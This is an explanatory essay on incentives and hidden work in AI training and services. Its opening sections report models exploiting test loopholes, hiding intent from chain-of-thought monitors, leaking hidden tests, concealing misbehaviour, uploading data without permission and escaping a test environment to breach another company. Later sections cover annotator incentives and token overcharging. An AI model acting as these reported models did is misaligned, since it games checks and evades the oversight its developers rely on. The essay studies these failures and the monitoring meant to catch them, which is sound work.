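Suppose a model can write a program honestly, which passes the tests 60% of the time, or exploit a loophole in the tests, which always works. It can exploit the loophole with or without mentioning it in its reasoning. A passing program earns a reward of 1, and the developer considers subtracting 1 from the reward whenever the reasoning mentions a loophole.

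| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the program honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Exploits the loophole and mentions it | 1 | 0 |
| Exploits the loophole without mentioning it | 1 | 1 |

Without a penalty on reasoning that mentions the loophole, training rewards exploiting it equally whether or not the reasoning mentions it. With the penalty, training favours exploiting it silently, so the reasoning becomes a less accurate record of how the model reached its answer, and the model still exploits the loophole. A penalty for the exploit itself works better. If an inspection of the program catches the exploit with probability $p$ and then cancels the reward, silent exploitation earns an average reward of $1-p$, and honest work earns more once $p$ exceeds 0.4.

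A real model may not fit the predicted pattern as neatly, because it may need to work through a complicated exploit in writing before carrying it out. Still, OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that pattern in training. A monitor that read the models' reasoning could detect exploits, but penalising "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and led models to hide their intent.

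Exposing a model's reasoning to graders does not always do obvious damage. OpenAI later discovered that automated graders had accidentally scored the reasoning in some training runs for recent models. It presented evidence that the reasoning remained just as useful to monitors, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with its analysis. A grader that sees the reasoning while judging something else probably puts less pressure on it than one that penalises particular thoughts, so the two findings are compatible.

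OpenAI has also run broader tests of monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from the available evidence. It found that models which reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale of today's leading models doesn't appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. These are overall results, so monitorability could still decline on tasks that a model can do with little written reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* argues that current models' limited control over their reasoning is reassuring. That protection may weaken as models improve.

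A developer can sometimes make a model's reasoning easier to monitor by using more computation. OpenAI found that a smaller model reasoning for longer can match a larger one reasoning briefly and be easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation this requires a "monitorability tax".

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. They recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders so that models don't learn to evade monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The accidental grading shows that a developer has to check that its training system follows such a rule. The guidelines also recommend that developers avoid rewarding reward hacks, adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. In *Managing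 frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI says it now evaluates monitorability during training as well as before release.

Hiding the reasoning from graders doesn't remove every incentive for a model to conceal things, because monitors still read the reasoning and staff act on what the monitors find. If staff keep adjusting the training until the alerts stop, they may end up with a model that behaves better or one that leaves less evidence.

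### How much cheating have researchers measured?

The clearest measurement comes from METR (2026), an independent tester of AI systems. In June 2026, it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

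In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
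| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR usually counts runs in which the model cheated as failures. This may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting these runs as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, and discarding them leaves no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR considers none of the resulting estimates robust. A buyer who saw only which tasks passed would have arrived at the highest estimate, which is more than twenty times the lowest.

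METR cautions that the wording of prompts and task instructions also affects how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review was about confidential information and didn't change its conclusions.

METR was also somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved. It credits OpenAI with monitoring internal use, sharing incidents with METR and not training against the chain of thought. METR would worry more if a future model showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. One of the incidents OpenAI shared already involved a model trying to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

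In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour during training or evaluation. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes a model that left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. Another uploaded a file of research data to the internet without permission so that it could cite it in its answer. OpenAI said the reports described individual cases and didn't indicate how often such things happen.

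These cases show that capable models sometimes cheat, and METR's results show that they can cheat often enough to ruin a measurement. But this evidence doesn't isolate the cause. To test whether outcome rewards cause the cheating, and how much they contribute, researchers would have to train copies of the same model with different rewards and compare their behaviour.

### Inspecting the work during training

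Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, with a second AI model as the inspector. One model, the solver, produces an answer, and the other, the auditor, decides whether to check it. Both learn from rewards, so the auditor may stop checking if checking doesn't increase its reward.

In the theoretical version, the solver gains $\Omega$ from giving a persuasive but wrong answer, and loses $P$ if the auditor catches it. The auditor earns $c$ for a catch, loses $f$ for challenging a good answer, and pays $a$ for each check. Neither gains by changing its behaviour when

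$$\text{share of good answers} = \frac{c-a}{c+f}, \qquad \text{share of answers checked} = \frac{\Omega}{P}.$$

If $\Omega$ is 0.2 and $P$ is 1, the auditor checks 20% of answers. With $c = 1$, $f = 0.5$ and $a = 0.1$, 60% of answers are good. Doubling the solver's penalty, $P$, halves the checks to 10% but leaves the share of good answers at 60%. The higher penalty makes the solver more careful at first, but this makes checking less worthwhile, so the auditor checks less until the solver is no more careful than before. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch, $c$, from 1 to 4 increases the share of good answers to about 87%.

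The paradox arises because the auditor chooses how often to check. A developer can instead fix the rate in advance. With the same figures, checking slightly more than 20% of answers makes a good answer the solver's best choice every time, and doubling the penalty lets the developer check half as often without losing quality. Agarwal and colleagues also find that training doesn't reliably settle at the balance their formula describes, so they adjust the rewards during training.

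They tested this on programming problems with two copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, one as solver and one as auditor. The solver either wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor could then write one test to expose a bug. An automatic controller chose among eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had led to better results by the developer's scoring. The developer scored a correct program 1, a refusal 0.1, and a buggy program 0.5 if the auditor caught the bug or −1 if it missed it.

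| Training method | Wrong programs as a share of all responses at the end |
|---|---|
| Auditor, with rewards adjusted during training | 28.6% |
| Auditor, with a fixed detailed reward | 59.8% |
| Auditor, with a fixed reward for correctness | 60.8% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |

The rate was 61.9% at the start, so only the adjusted rewards made much difference. Adding an auditor achieved little by itself.

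Some of the improvement came from answering less often. On 400 problems from a separate benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the adjusted method produced wrong programs 56.75% of the time, compared with 84% for the fixed reward for correctness. When the model answered, it was more reliable, but it declined so often that it solved fewer problems overall. It scored worse than before training on the developer's table of priorities. Rewarding a model for declining can also distort its behavior. In another test, a solver trained alone with a small positive reward for declining learned to decline almost everything.

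Agarwal and colleagues ran each method only once, so chance may explain part of the differences. They could also check whether a program was correct by running it against known tests, which isn't possible for many tasks. The methods used the same number of training steps, but those with an auditor needed more computation to write and run the auditor's tests.

OpenAI's monitoring gives an idea of how much computation inspection takes at a larger scale. In August 2026, the company described a system that examines a model's internal activity at every token it produces and sends anything suspicious to automated investigators. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the system adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the models it monitors.

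OpenAI expanded its monitoring after July 2026, when its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. It later replayed the recorded activity through the new monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew about this incident, so the replay is weak evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar one. In September, however, the system flagged a new escape to the internet within 15 minutes, while the training run was still under way.

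## What do developers receive when they buy data or fine-tuning?

Developers usually have to buy the human judgements used to train reward models, which score a language model's answers. They also buy labels, such as whether a post is abusive, written examples of good answers, and training tasks, which are problems with a grader that a model can train on. Some developers recruit workers directly through online marketplaces such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, while others go through vendors such as Scale AI and Appen. A developer can also hire a contractor to train or fine-tune the model.

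### What each form of payment rewards

Suppose a developer pays $1 for each comparison of two answers. An annotator who takes four minutes to read both earns $15 an hour, and one who skims them in a minute earns $60. Both give the developer the same thing, a mark next to one of the answers. The factory workers whose defect rate nearly doubled under an output bonus faced a similar choice between speed and care. Other forms of payment remove the reason to hurry but reward different shortcuts.

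| What the developer pays for | What it can easily check | Shortcut that pays |
|---|---|---|
| Each item | Quantity and format | Skimming, guessing, pasting in a language model's answer |
| Each hour | Time logged | Working slowly or without concentrating |
| Each item that matches an expected answer | The match | Predicting the expected answer instead of judging |
| Each batch from a vendor | The batch's score on an acceptance test | Doing just enough to pass |

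Buying through a vendor adds a second relationship that the developer can't see, between the vendor and its workers. The developer sets terms for the vendor, which then sets terms for the workers and keeps whatever it saves by using cheaper labour whose work still passes the test.

Preference ratings are especially hard to check, for two reasons given in *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Careful people can prefer different answers, so a rating often has no correct value. Developers also train on ratings from many people at once, so they can learn little about any one rater from the finished model's performance. The paper cites estimates that more than 20% of the preferences in many datasets are noise, though not all of that noise comes from carelessness.

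Evidence from inside the vendors is mostly anecdotal. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai et al., 2025) quotes a Reddit user who had earned almost $2,000 on the annotation platform Outlier and complained that people "tried to cheat and scam the system". One worker's impression doesn't show how common cheating is.

### How many workers use a language model?

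Some people who do paid tasks online take the shortcut of using a language model without disclosing it. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers did this when asked to summarise a text. Chatbots are good at writing summaries, so the estimate may not apply to other work.

In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026) paid 250 people to complete a survey about drones and privacy, at $1.25 for the five-minute version, and recorded keystrokes and pasted text. They flagged anyone who copied a question and pasted in outside text, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted using a language model. On the five-minute version, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

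Participants from both marketplaces had approval ratings above 98%, so a good record protected the buyer very little. Every Prolific participant denied using a language model, including those the keystroke data had flagged, even though Xu and Malkin had promised that an admission wouldn't affect anyone's pay. The usage percentages are still estimates, since Xu and Malkin couldn't confirm who had used a model. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

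Xu and Malkin found that doubling both the length of a survey and its pay didn't lead to more AI use on Prolific. When they asked participants there not to use AI, they flagged nobody, but they had flagged only four of 50 people in the ordinary survey, so the difference could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting for another 51 people and estimated that at least 27.5% of them may still have used a language model. In the same group, 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to one about data policies. Some participants appear to have found another shortcut, since blocking copying and pasting gave them no reason to do the work.

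Researchers who buy this kind of work often don't know what to look for. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had paid online workers for written answers, 44 had noticed language-model use. The share was higher, at 60%, among researchers with more than five years' experience, which suggests that others had missed it.

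Unusually fast completion and an AI-like style tied as the most common warning signs among the 44 researchers. But in Xu and Malkin's data, suspected users took longer, with a median of about ten minutes against six for everyone else. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the data don't support screening by speed. Six of the 44 researchers had left suspected answers in their data without any special treatment.

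Whether this harms a developer depends on what it wanted. A language model's correct answer to a factual question may be as useful as a person's, but its answers are less useful when the developer wants opinions or natural writing. Xu and Malkin found that answers suspected of coming from a language model were longer and covered more themes, but resembled one another more closely. A developer that pays for the variety of human answers and receives model-written ones could have generated them itself for much less.

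Neither study covers annotators who work for an AI data vendor. Vendors may train and monitor their workers more closely, but workers who write for pay all day also have more to gain from a tool that speeds up their writing.

### Checking some items against known answers

The usual remedy is to mix in golden questions, which are items whose answers the buyer already knows. In the scheme Liu and colleagues analyse, annotators receive base pay plus a bonus if they do well enough on these questions.

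To see how large the bonus has to be, suppose an annotator compares 100 pairs of answers. Careful reading costs the annotator $10 more in time and effort than guessing, and base pay covers everything else. A careful annotator gets 95% of the golden questions right and a guesser gets 50%. Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Delegated Classification*, prove that when a supplier has only two options, the smallest bonus that works is

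$$B = \frac{\text{extra cost of careful work}}{P(\text{careful work passes}) - P(\text{careless work passes})},$$

with the pass mark at the lowest score that careful work is more likely to produce than careless work.

| Golden questions among the 100 | Pass mark | Chance that a careful annotator passes | Chance that a guesser passes | Smallest bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 95% | 50% | $22.22 |
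| 5 | 4 | 98% | 19% | $12.66 |
| 10 | 8 | 99% | 5% | $10.71 |
| 20 | 16 | 99.7% | 0.6% | $10.09 |

If the buyer checks a tenth of the work, the bonus is only 7% more than careful work costs, so doubling the number of checks saves the buyer little.

This assumes that the annotator either reads everything or guesses everything. A shrewder annotator would read 85 pairs and guess the other 15. With ten golden questions, they would pass about 90% of the time and come out $1.10 ahead, compared with $0.59 for reading all 100. The buyer can make reading everything the best choice again by raising the pass mark to nine and the bonus to about $11.07. But a careful annotator will now miss the bonus 9% of the time through bad luck, and one who dislikes risk will want extra pay for that.

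Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this. If annotators' effort were fixed comfortably above the pass mark, the chance of wrongly failing them would fall exponentially as the buyer added checks. But annotators respond to a more precise test by aiming closer to the pass mark, so the loss compared with the first-best falls much more slowly, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ for $n$ checks. Their paper *How Humans Help LLMs* shows that paying in proportion to the average checked quality does better, with a loss proportional to $1/n$. Going from 25 checks to 100 would cut the loss by about 58% with a single pass mark and by 75% with proportional pay. These rates describe large numbers of checks, so they are only a rough guide for a buyer with a few dozen.

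The answers to golden questions must be certain, because a buyer can't tell guessing from thought when reasonable people split evenly. The questions must also look like the ordinary items, or annotators will spot them and be careful only on those. Liu and colleagues propose using the pairs on which a reward model is most confident. In most of the six human preference datasets they tested, the model's choice matched the human choice on more than 90% of the 10% of pairs with the highest confidence.

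They then compared these questions with a common alternative, an item that tells the annotator which option to select, in an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific. The gap in accuracy on ordinary items between annotators who passed every check and those who failed at least one was larger with the realistic questions, so these were better at identifying careful workers. But the annotators' own answers determined which group they fell into, so the comparison doesn't show that the questions or the bonus made anyone more careful.

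Workers who compare notes can also learn to recognise golden questions if a buyer has only a few, so Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred. Undisclosed use of language models is a harder problem. A pair that is easy for a reward model is probably easy for a chatbot too, so an annotator who pastes everything into one should pass. Golden questions catch guessing, but they may reward chatbot use, which Xu and Malkin often found on Mechanical Turk.

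### Paying annotators to agree

When there are no known answers, a buyer can give the same item to two annotators and pay them if they agree. But two annotators who always choose the first answer agree every time. The buyer can correct for this by subtracting how often their choices match on unrelated items. If careful annotators agree on 80% of shared items and match on 50% of unrelated ones, they score 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Two annotators who always choose the first answer score 1 − 1 = 0, and so do two who flip coins.

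The correction fails if both annotators consult the same language model. If their answers then match 95% of the time on shared items and 50% on unrelated ones, they score 0.45, more than the careful pair. Paying for agreement also discourages annotators from reporting minority views, even well-founded ones.

A buyer can show annotators the same pairs twice and check whether their choices match, instead of comparing those choices with an expert's. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu et al.) proposes this kind of self-consistency check because an expert and a careful annotator may have different tastes. Suppose a careful annotator agrees with an expert on 70% of pairs but repeats their own earlier choice on 90%. Someone choosing at random would score 50% on both tests, so the self-consistency test separates the two annotators by 40 points instead of 20, and the buyer needs fewer checks to tell them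 apart. However, an annotator who always picks the longer answer would be perfectly consistent without reading either one.

### Low effort or honest disagreement?

All of these remedies risk punishing people who worked carefully and reached a different conclusion. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to distinguish such disagreement from careless work. It takes 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty, and has the language model GPT-4o judge which of two answers better follows each one. Each pair of answers then falls into one of three groups.

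- In a consensus, at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other.
- In a conflict, some principles favour one answer and some favour the other, so the annotator has to decide which matters more.
- In cases of indifference, no principle favours either answer.

Annotators can legitimately disagree when the principles for choosing between two responses conflict, and their disagreement is uninformative when the principles favor neither response. A choice looks like a mistake only when the principles agree on one response and the annotator picks the other. In two widely used safety preference datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, the principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of pairs. Where the principles agreed, the human choice went against them 28.9% of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

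A coin-flipper goes against the consensus half the time, so these figures aren't the rate of careless work. If guessing were the only cause, guessers would have produced about 58% of the consensus labels in the first set and 29% in the second. These percentages are better seen as upper limits, because other causes probably contributed. The annotators weren't working from these 21 principles, and Anthropic had largely let its workers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. GPT-4o's judgements also contain errors. Two other language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, went against the consensus in 9.3% and 15.6% of cases in Anthropic's set, which fatigue or saving time can't explain.

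Whatever the cause, the developer's model learns from the result. Reward models that Buyl and colleagues trained on Anthropic's dataset went against the consensus in about 22% of cases, almost as often as the humans had.

The three groups also suggest when a buyer should pay a bonus for the expected answer. Such a bonus makes sense in consensus cases. In conflict cases, it would reward annotators for guessing the buyer's priorities, so a buyer who wants their honest view does better to pay the same for either choice. Nobody has yet tested whether annotators paid this way work more carefully.

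### Buying a trained model

*Delegated Classification*, by Saig and colleagues, studies a buyer who outsources the training itself. In its example, a hospital pays a company for a system to decide which patients to admit. The company chooses how many training examples to buy, and it can save money by labelling only part of the data, buying cheap labels or not removing faulty records. The hospital sees only the system's accuracy on a set of test cases and pays according to that score.

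Suppose a large dataset costs the company $10,000 more than a small one and raises the system's accuracy from 80% to 90%. The hospital tests the system on 100 cases. By the formula for golden questions, the best pass mark is 86, which the system reaches 93% of the time with the large dataset and 8% of the time with the small one. The smallest bonus that makes the large dataset worth its extra cost to the company is then about $11,800.

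If the hospital is too optimistic and sets the pass mark at 95, even the larger dataset passes only 6% of the time. The expected bonus is then about $680, so the company buys the small dataset. Saig and colleagues found the same pattern with real learning curves, which show how accuracy rises with the amount of data. When the buyer slightly overestimated what more data would achieve, accuracy collapsed because the supplier was best off using the smallest dataset available. When the buyer underestimated it, accuracy fell only gradually. A buyer who is unsure is therefore safer setting the pass mark a little low.

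The price also depends on how clearly the test separates good work from bad. Saig and colleagues compared two training methods that both needed about 23,000 examples to reach 94% accuracy. A buyer training its own system would pay the same for either. A buyer outsourcing the training needed a much larger budget for one method because that method's scores under high and low effort were harder to tell apart. A larger test set reduces the budget needed.

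The buyer's test set can't grow without limit, though. Ananthakrishnan, Bates and colleagues (2023) point out in *Delegating Data Collection in Decentralized Machine Learning* that a buyer with enough test data would do better to train a model on it. They also assume that the supplier can't see the test cases before delivering the model. A supplier that saw them early might train on them and score well with very little other data.

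### What the test leaves out

*Delegated Classification* assumes that the training data and the test cases come from the same population, and that the supplier hides only how much data it used. A real contractor also chooses which data to use. For example, if the hospital requires 90% accuracy, the company could collect examples of both common and rare conditions, or save money by leaving out the rare ones.

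| | Common and rare conditions | Common conditions only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on common conditions | 92% | 94% |
| Accuracy on rare conditions | 85% | 40% |
| Score if the test has only common conditions | 92% | 94% |
| Accuracy if 10% of patients have rare conditions | 91.3% | 88.6% |
| Accuracy if 2% of patients have rare conditions | 91.9% | 92.9% |

If the test contains only common conditions, the cheaper system scores higher, and a larger bonus would only strengthen the company's preference for it. If the test also includes rare conditions as often as they occur among real patients, the cheaper system scores lower when they make up 10% of cases. At 2%, it still scores higher overall, although it is wrong about most patients with rare conditions. The hospital would need to set a separate pass mark for those patients and include enough of them in the test to measure the system's accuracy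 on them.

That works only for failures the hospital has thought of. A developer who commissions fine-tuning for a customer-service model may test whether it answers billing questions correctly, but not whether it still refuses to reveal another customer's details. Buyers face the same problem in procurement when they can't write some aspect of quality into the contract.

### When the supplier writes the terms

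So far the buyer has set the terms, but companies that sell machine-learning services usually publish their own. In *Agent-Designed Contracts*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli (2024) study a provider that offers a menu of options, each promising a certain kind of work at a price that depends on the outcome. The customer picks an option but can't see whether the provider does the promised work. The researchers look for menus under which the provider profits most by keeping its promise.

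This requirement sets a minimum price, or price floor, for good work. In the first worked example, where high effort cost 2 and doubled the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8, the floor is an expected payment of 4. A provider that promised high effort for an expected payment of 3 would earn 1 after costs if it kept its promise, but 1.5 if it slacked. Customers should therefore distrust a price below this floor, even if it covers the cost of high effort.

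Who writes the terms also affects how hard the supplier works. When the buyer in that example set the bonus, it accepted low effort to avoid paying rent. A supplier that knows success is worth 8 to the buyer can charge 8 for each success. It then earns 4.4 from high effort and 3.2 from low effort, so it chooses high effort. The outcome is efficient, but the buyer gains nothing.

Providers rarely know what success is worth to each customer. Suppose it is worth 8 to half of them and 5.5 to the rest. The provider could charge everyone 5.5 for success, work hard for all of them and earn 2.4 per customer. It earns more by offering a premium service at 6.75 per success and a basic service at a flat fee of 2.2. Customers who value success more choose premium, the others choose basic, and the provider earns 2.8 per customer on average. Basic customers get low effort, although high effort would be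 worth 0.2 more to them than it costs the provider. The provider withholds it because a better basic service would tempt premium customers to switch.

With many kinds of customer, finding the most profitable menu soon becomes impractical. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that if P and NP are different, as computer scientists conjecture, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best profit. Short menus are easier to find. If the provider has five ways of doing the work and there are at least five kinds of customer, the best two-option menu earns at least two-fifths of what the best full menu would.

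These menus protect a customer only if the customer can observe the outcome and value it correctly. Bernasconi and colleagues suggest a trained model's test error as one such outcome. A hospital that paid based on test error would still need a test that covered the rare conditions it treats.

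## What do model providers gain when customers cannot see the work?

A model provider makes at least three choices that its customers can't verify: how many tokens it reports the model used, how much the model reasons before answering, and which model answers. Whether the provider gains by doing more work or less work depends on how it charges.

### What each price makes profitable

Suppose a provider charges $10 per million tokens for a model that costs $6 per million tokens to run. It can answer a request with brief reasoning (20,000 tokens) or long reasoning (50,000 tokens). It also has a model that costs $2 per million tokens to run and gives answers that look much the same. Instead of charging by the token, it could charge a fixed 35 cents per task.

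| What the provider does | Profit when it charges per token | Profit when it charges 35 cents per task |
|---|---|---|
| Brief reasoning | 8 cents | 23 cents |
| Long reasoning | 20 cents | 5 cents |
| Brief reasoning, reporting 10% more tokens than the model used | 10 cents | 23 cents |
| Brief reasoning by the cheaper model, sold as the better one | 16 cents | 31 cents |

Under per-token pricing, a provider can profit by reasoning for longer and by overstating the token count. A supplier reimbursed for its costs had no reason to save, but a provider that earns a margin on every token gains by using more of them. As in procurement, a fixed price rewards saving, so the provider prefers brief reasoning, and it gains nothing from overstating the count. Serving the cheaper model is profitable under both pricing schemes, because neither charge depends on which model did the work.

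A subscription resembles a fixed price per task. If a customer pays $35 a month and sends 100 requests, the provider again receives 35 cents per request. But one more request brings the provider no extra revenue and costs it at least 12 cents if it uses the advertised model, so it has a reason to discourage heavy use. A provider that charges per task is paid for every extra request, including those a customer sends because the first answer was wrong.

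In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) make the same prediction about the two dominant pricing schemes. Providers can profit from wordy answers under per-token pricing and from lower quality under subscriptions.

### Reporting more tokens than the model used

A provider can inflate a token count without changing the answer, because the same text can divide into tokens in several ways and the customer sees only the text. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and double the charge for the word.

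Billing by reported tokens can be analysed as a moral hazard problem in which the supplier sets the payment rule. The provider's costs depend on the tokens the model actually used, while its revenue depends on the tokens it reports. If two reports cost the same to prepare, the longer one is more profitable. The customer gets the same text either way, so the answer doesn't reveal the overcharge.

One possible safeguard is to make providers disclose how likely the model was to choose each token. Most providers limit a model to its likelier options at each step, so a reported token outside that range would be evidence of a false count. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest split that would pass this check is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. A dishonest provider therefore can't expect to overcharge by the maximum without risking exposure.

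It can still overcharge, but by a smaller amount. The researchers tested this on 600 real prompts with small open models. The results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct are below, and the first column is the share of probability covered by the options the model may choose from.

| Probability covered | Largest average overcharge | Added to an honest bill of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 11.2% | $112 |
| 95% | 1.8% | $18 |
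| 90% | 0.28% | $2.80 |

The extra revenue exceeded the cost of producing the false reports over a wide range of profit margins. These results come from a setting that makes a model's word choices more varied than usual, as a customer might want for creative writing. The researchers show that a provider could overcharge this way but present no evidence that any company does. A provider that discloses no probabilities could overcharge by more, because customers cannot use them to check its reports. An outside auditor could test the reported counts statistically, as *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes, but would need access to the model's probabilities.

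### Charging by the character

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose removing the incentive by charging for characters instead of tokens. "Damascus" has eight characters however the provider splits it.

They prove that no other kind of price works, as long as the charge for an answer is the sum of the charges for its tokens. The proof relies on single characters also being tokens. If "Damascus" cost more letter by letter than as two tokens, a provider would report the letters. If it cost less, a provider whose model had really produced the letters would report two tokens. The price must therefore be the same for every split, which makes it the sum of the prices of the individual characters.

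A provider can convert its price per token to a price per character by dividing by the average number of characters in a token. If tokens average four characters, $10 per million tokens becomes $2.50 per million characters, and the provider earns about the same overall. But its profit per token now varies from one answer to the next. An answer that averages two characters per token brings in $5 per million tokens and still costs the provider $6 per million to generate.

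Artola Velasco and colleagues estimated that a provider that used to earn a 40% margin would still profit on 93.3% of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's answers. It would lose money on answers with unusually few characters per token, such as answers to prompts in languages other than English. Providers would have a reason to develop better ways of splitting text in these languages, but until they did, they would also have a reason to avoid customers who use them.

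Per-character pricing also doesn't remove the incentives behind two of the provider's three choices, because the provider still earns more by giving a longer answer or using a cheaper model. It doesn't help with hidden reasoning either, because the customer can't count its characters or its tokens.

### How much reasoning is worth paying for?

Extra work isn't always padding. In the earlier example, long reasoning costs the provider an extra 18 cents. If it raises the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 90%, it is worthwhile whenever the customer values a correct answer at more than $1.80. A customer who values one at $5 gets too little reasoning at a fixed price, and the provider and customer together lose 32 cents. A customer who values one at $1 gets too much reasoning under per-token pricing, and together they lose 8 cents.

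Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Who Pays for Thinking?*, derive a general version of this threshold. They compare a provider that does more work because it charges per token with one that does less because its price is fixed. If customers would buy either service, and the extra work makes correct answers more likely, per-token pricing is better for everyone combined when a correct answer is worth more than

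$$v^* = \frac{d\,\Delta q^- + \ell\,\Delta\tau + \Delta C}{\Delta q^+}.$$

$\Delta q^+$ and $\Delta q^-$ are the changes in the chances of a correct and an incorrect answer, $d$ is the harm from an incorrect answer, $\ell\,\Delta\tau$ is the cost of the extra wait, and $\Delta C$ is the extra cost of computation. If each incorrect answer costs the customer $1 and the extra wait costs 4 cents, the threshold in the example falls from $1.80 to $1.20, because long reasoning also prevents some of these costly mistakes.

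Under per-token pricing, providers have an incentive to do more work only if the bill rises faster than their cost. Feng and Stiller tested this on 106 programming tasks, where the extra work was generating more candidate answers, most of which the customer would never see. For the three models with price lists on record, the bill rose faster than the cost in every configuration they measured.

They also consider who pays for the computers. Companies that sell access to a model often rent computers from a cloud company, and some pay with a share of their revenue. Suppose the cloud company bears the computing costs in the example and receives 70% of each bill. Under per-token pricing, long reasoning brings the cloud company another 21 cents at a cost of 18 cents, so both companies prefer long reasoning. At the fixed price of 35 cents, the cloud company gets 24.5 cents per task. It would lose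 money on long reasoning, while the company selling the model would earn the same either way. The amount of reasoning may therefore depend on a contract the customer has never seen.

Cheaper computing can even make the outcome worse. Suppose extra reasoning is worth 10 cents to the customer, adds 30 cents to the bill and costs the provider 40 cents, so the provider doesn't do it. If better technology cuts that cost to 20 cents, the provider starts doing it, gaining 10 cents while the customer loses 20. Together they are 10 cents worse off than before, unless the same technology also saves at least 10 cents on the basic answer.

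Providers can also lengthen the visible answer, for example by secretly instructing a model to elaborate. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, found that hidden interventions could make four open models' answers more than ten times as long on average, while accuracy fell by only 1.88 percentage points. They then tested 15 real services and flagged seven for behaviour consistent with this. In controlled tests, their method wrongly flagged honest services less than 2% of the time, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the seven flags. But they count any undisclosed intervention that lengthens the billed output, even one meant to improve answers, so the flags are evidence of hidden changes but don't show that providers intended to overcharge.

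### How much do honest bills vary?

Padding is hard for customers to spot from an unusually large bill because bills vary a great deal anyway, especially for AI agents that work on a task over many steps. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight leading models each attempt 500 software problems four times. For the same model and problem, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same task.

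If an honest bill for a job can be $4 one day and $8 the next, a customer billed $6.60 can't tell that 60 cents of it is padding.

The difficulty of a job doesn't reliably predict its token use either. Experts had estimated how long each problem would take a professional developer. Of the problems they expected to take less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem they expected to take over an hour. The models' forecasts of their own token use were consistently too low and correlated only weakly with actual use (0.39 at most).

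More tokens didn't reliably lead to better work. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest of the four runs to the next cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, models more often reopened and re-edited the same files. They also tended to use more tokens on the 100 problems that no model solved than on the 230 that all of them did, so a customer who pays by the token often pays most for failures. Nobody designed these runs to inflate a bill, so this waste doesn't show that a provider is exploiting its customers. However, a provider that charges per token has less reason to eliminate it.

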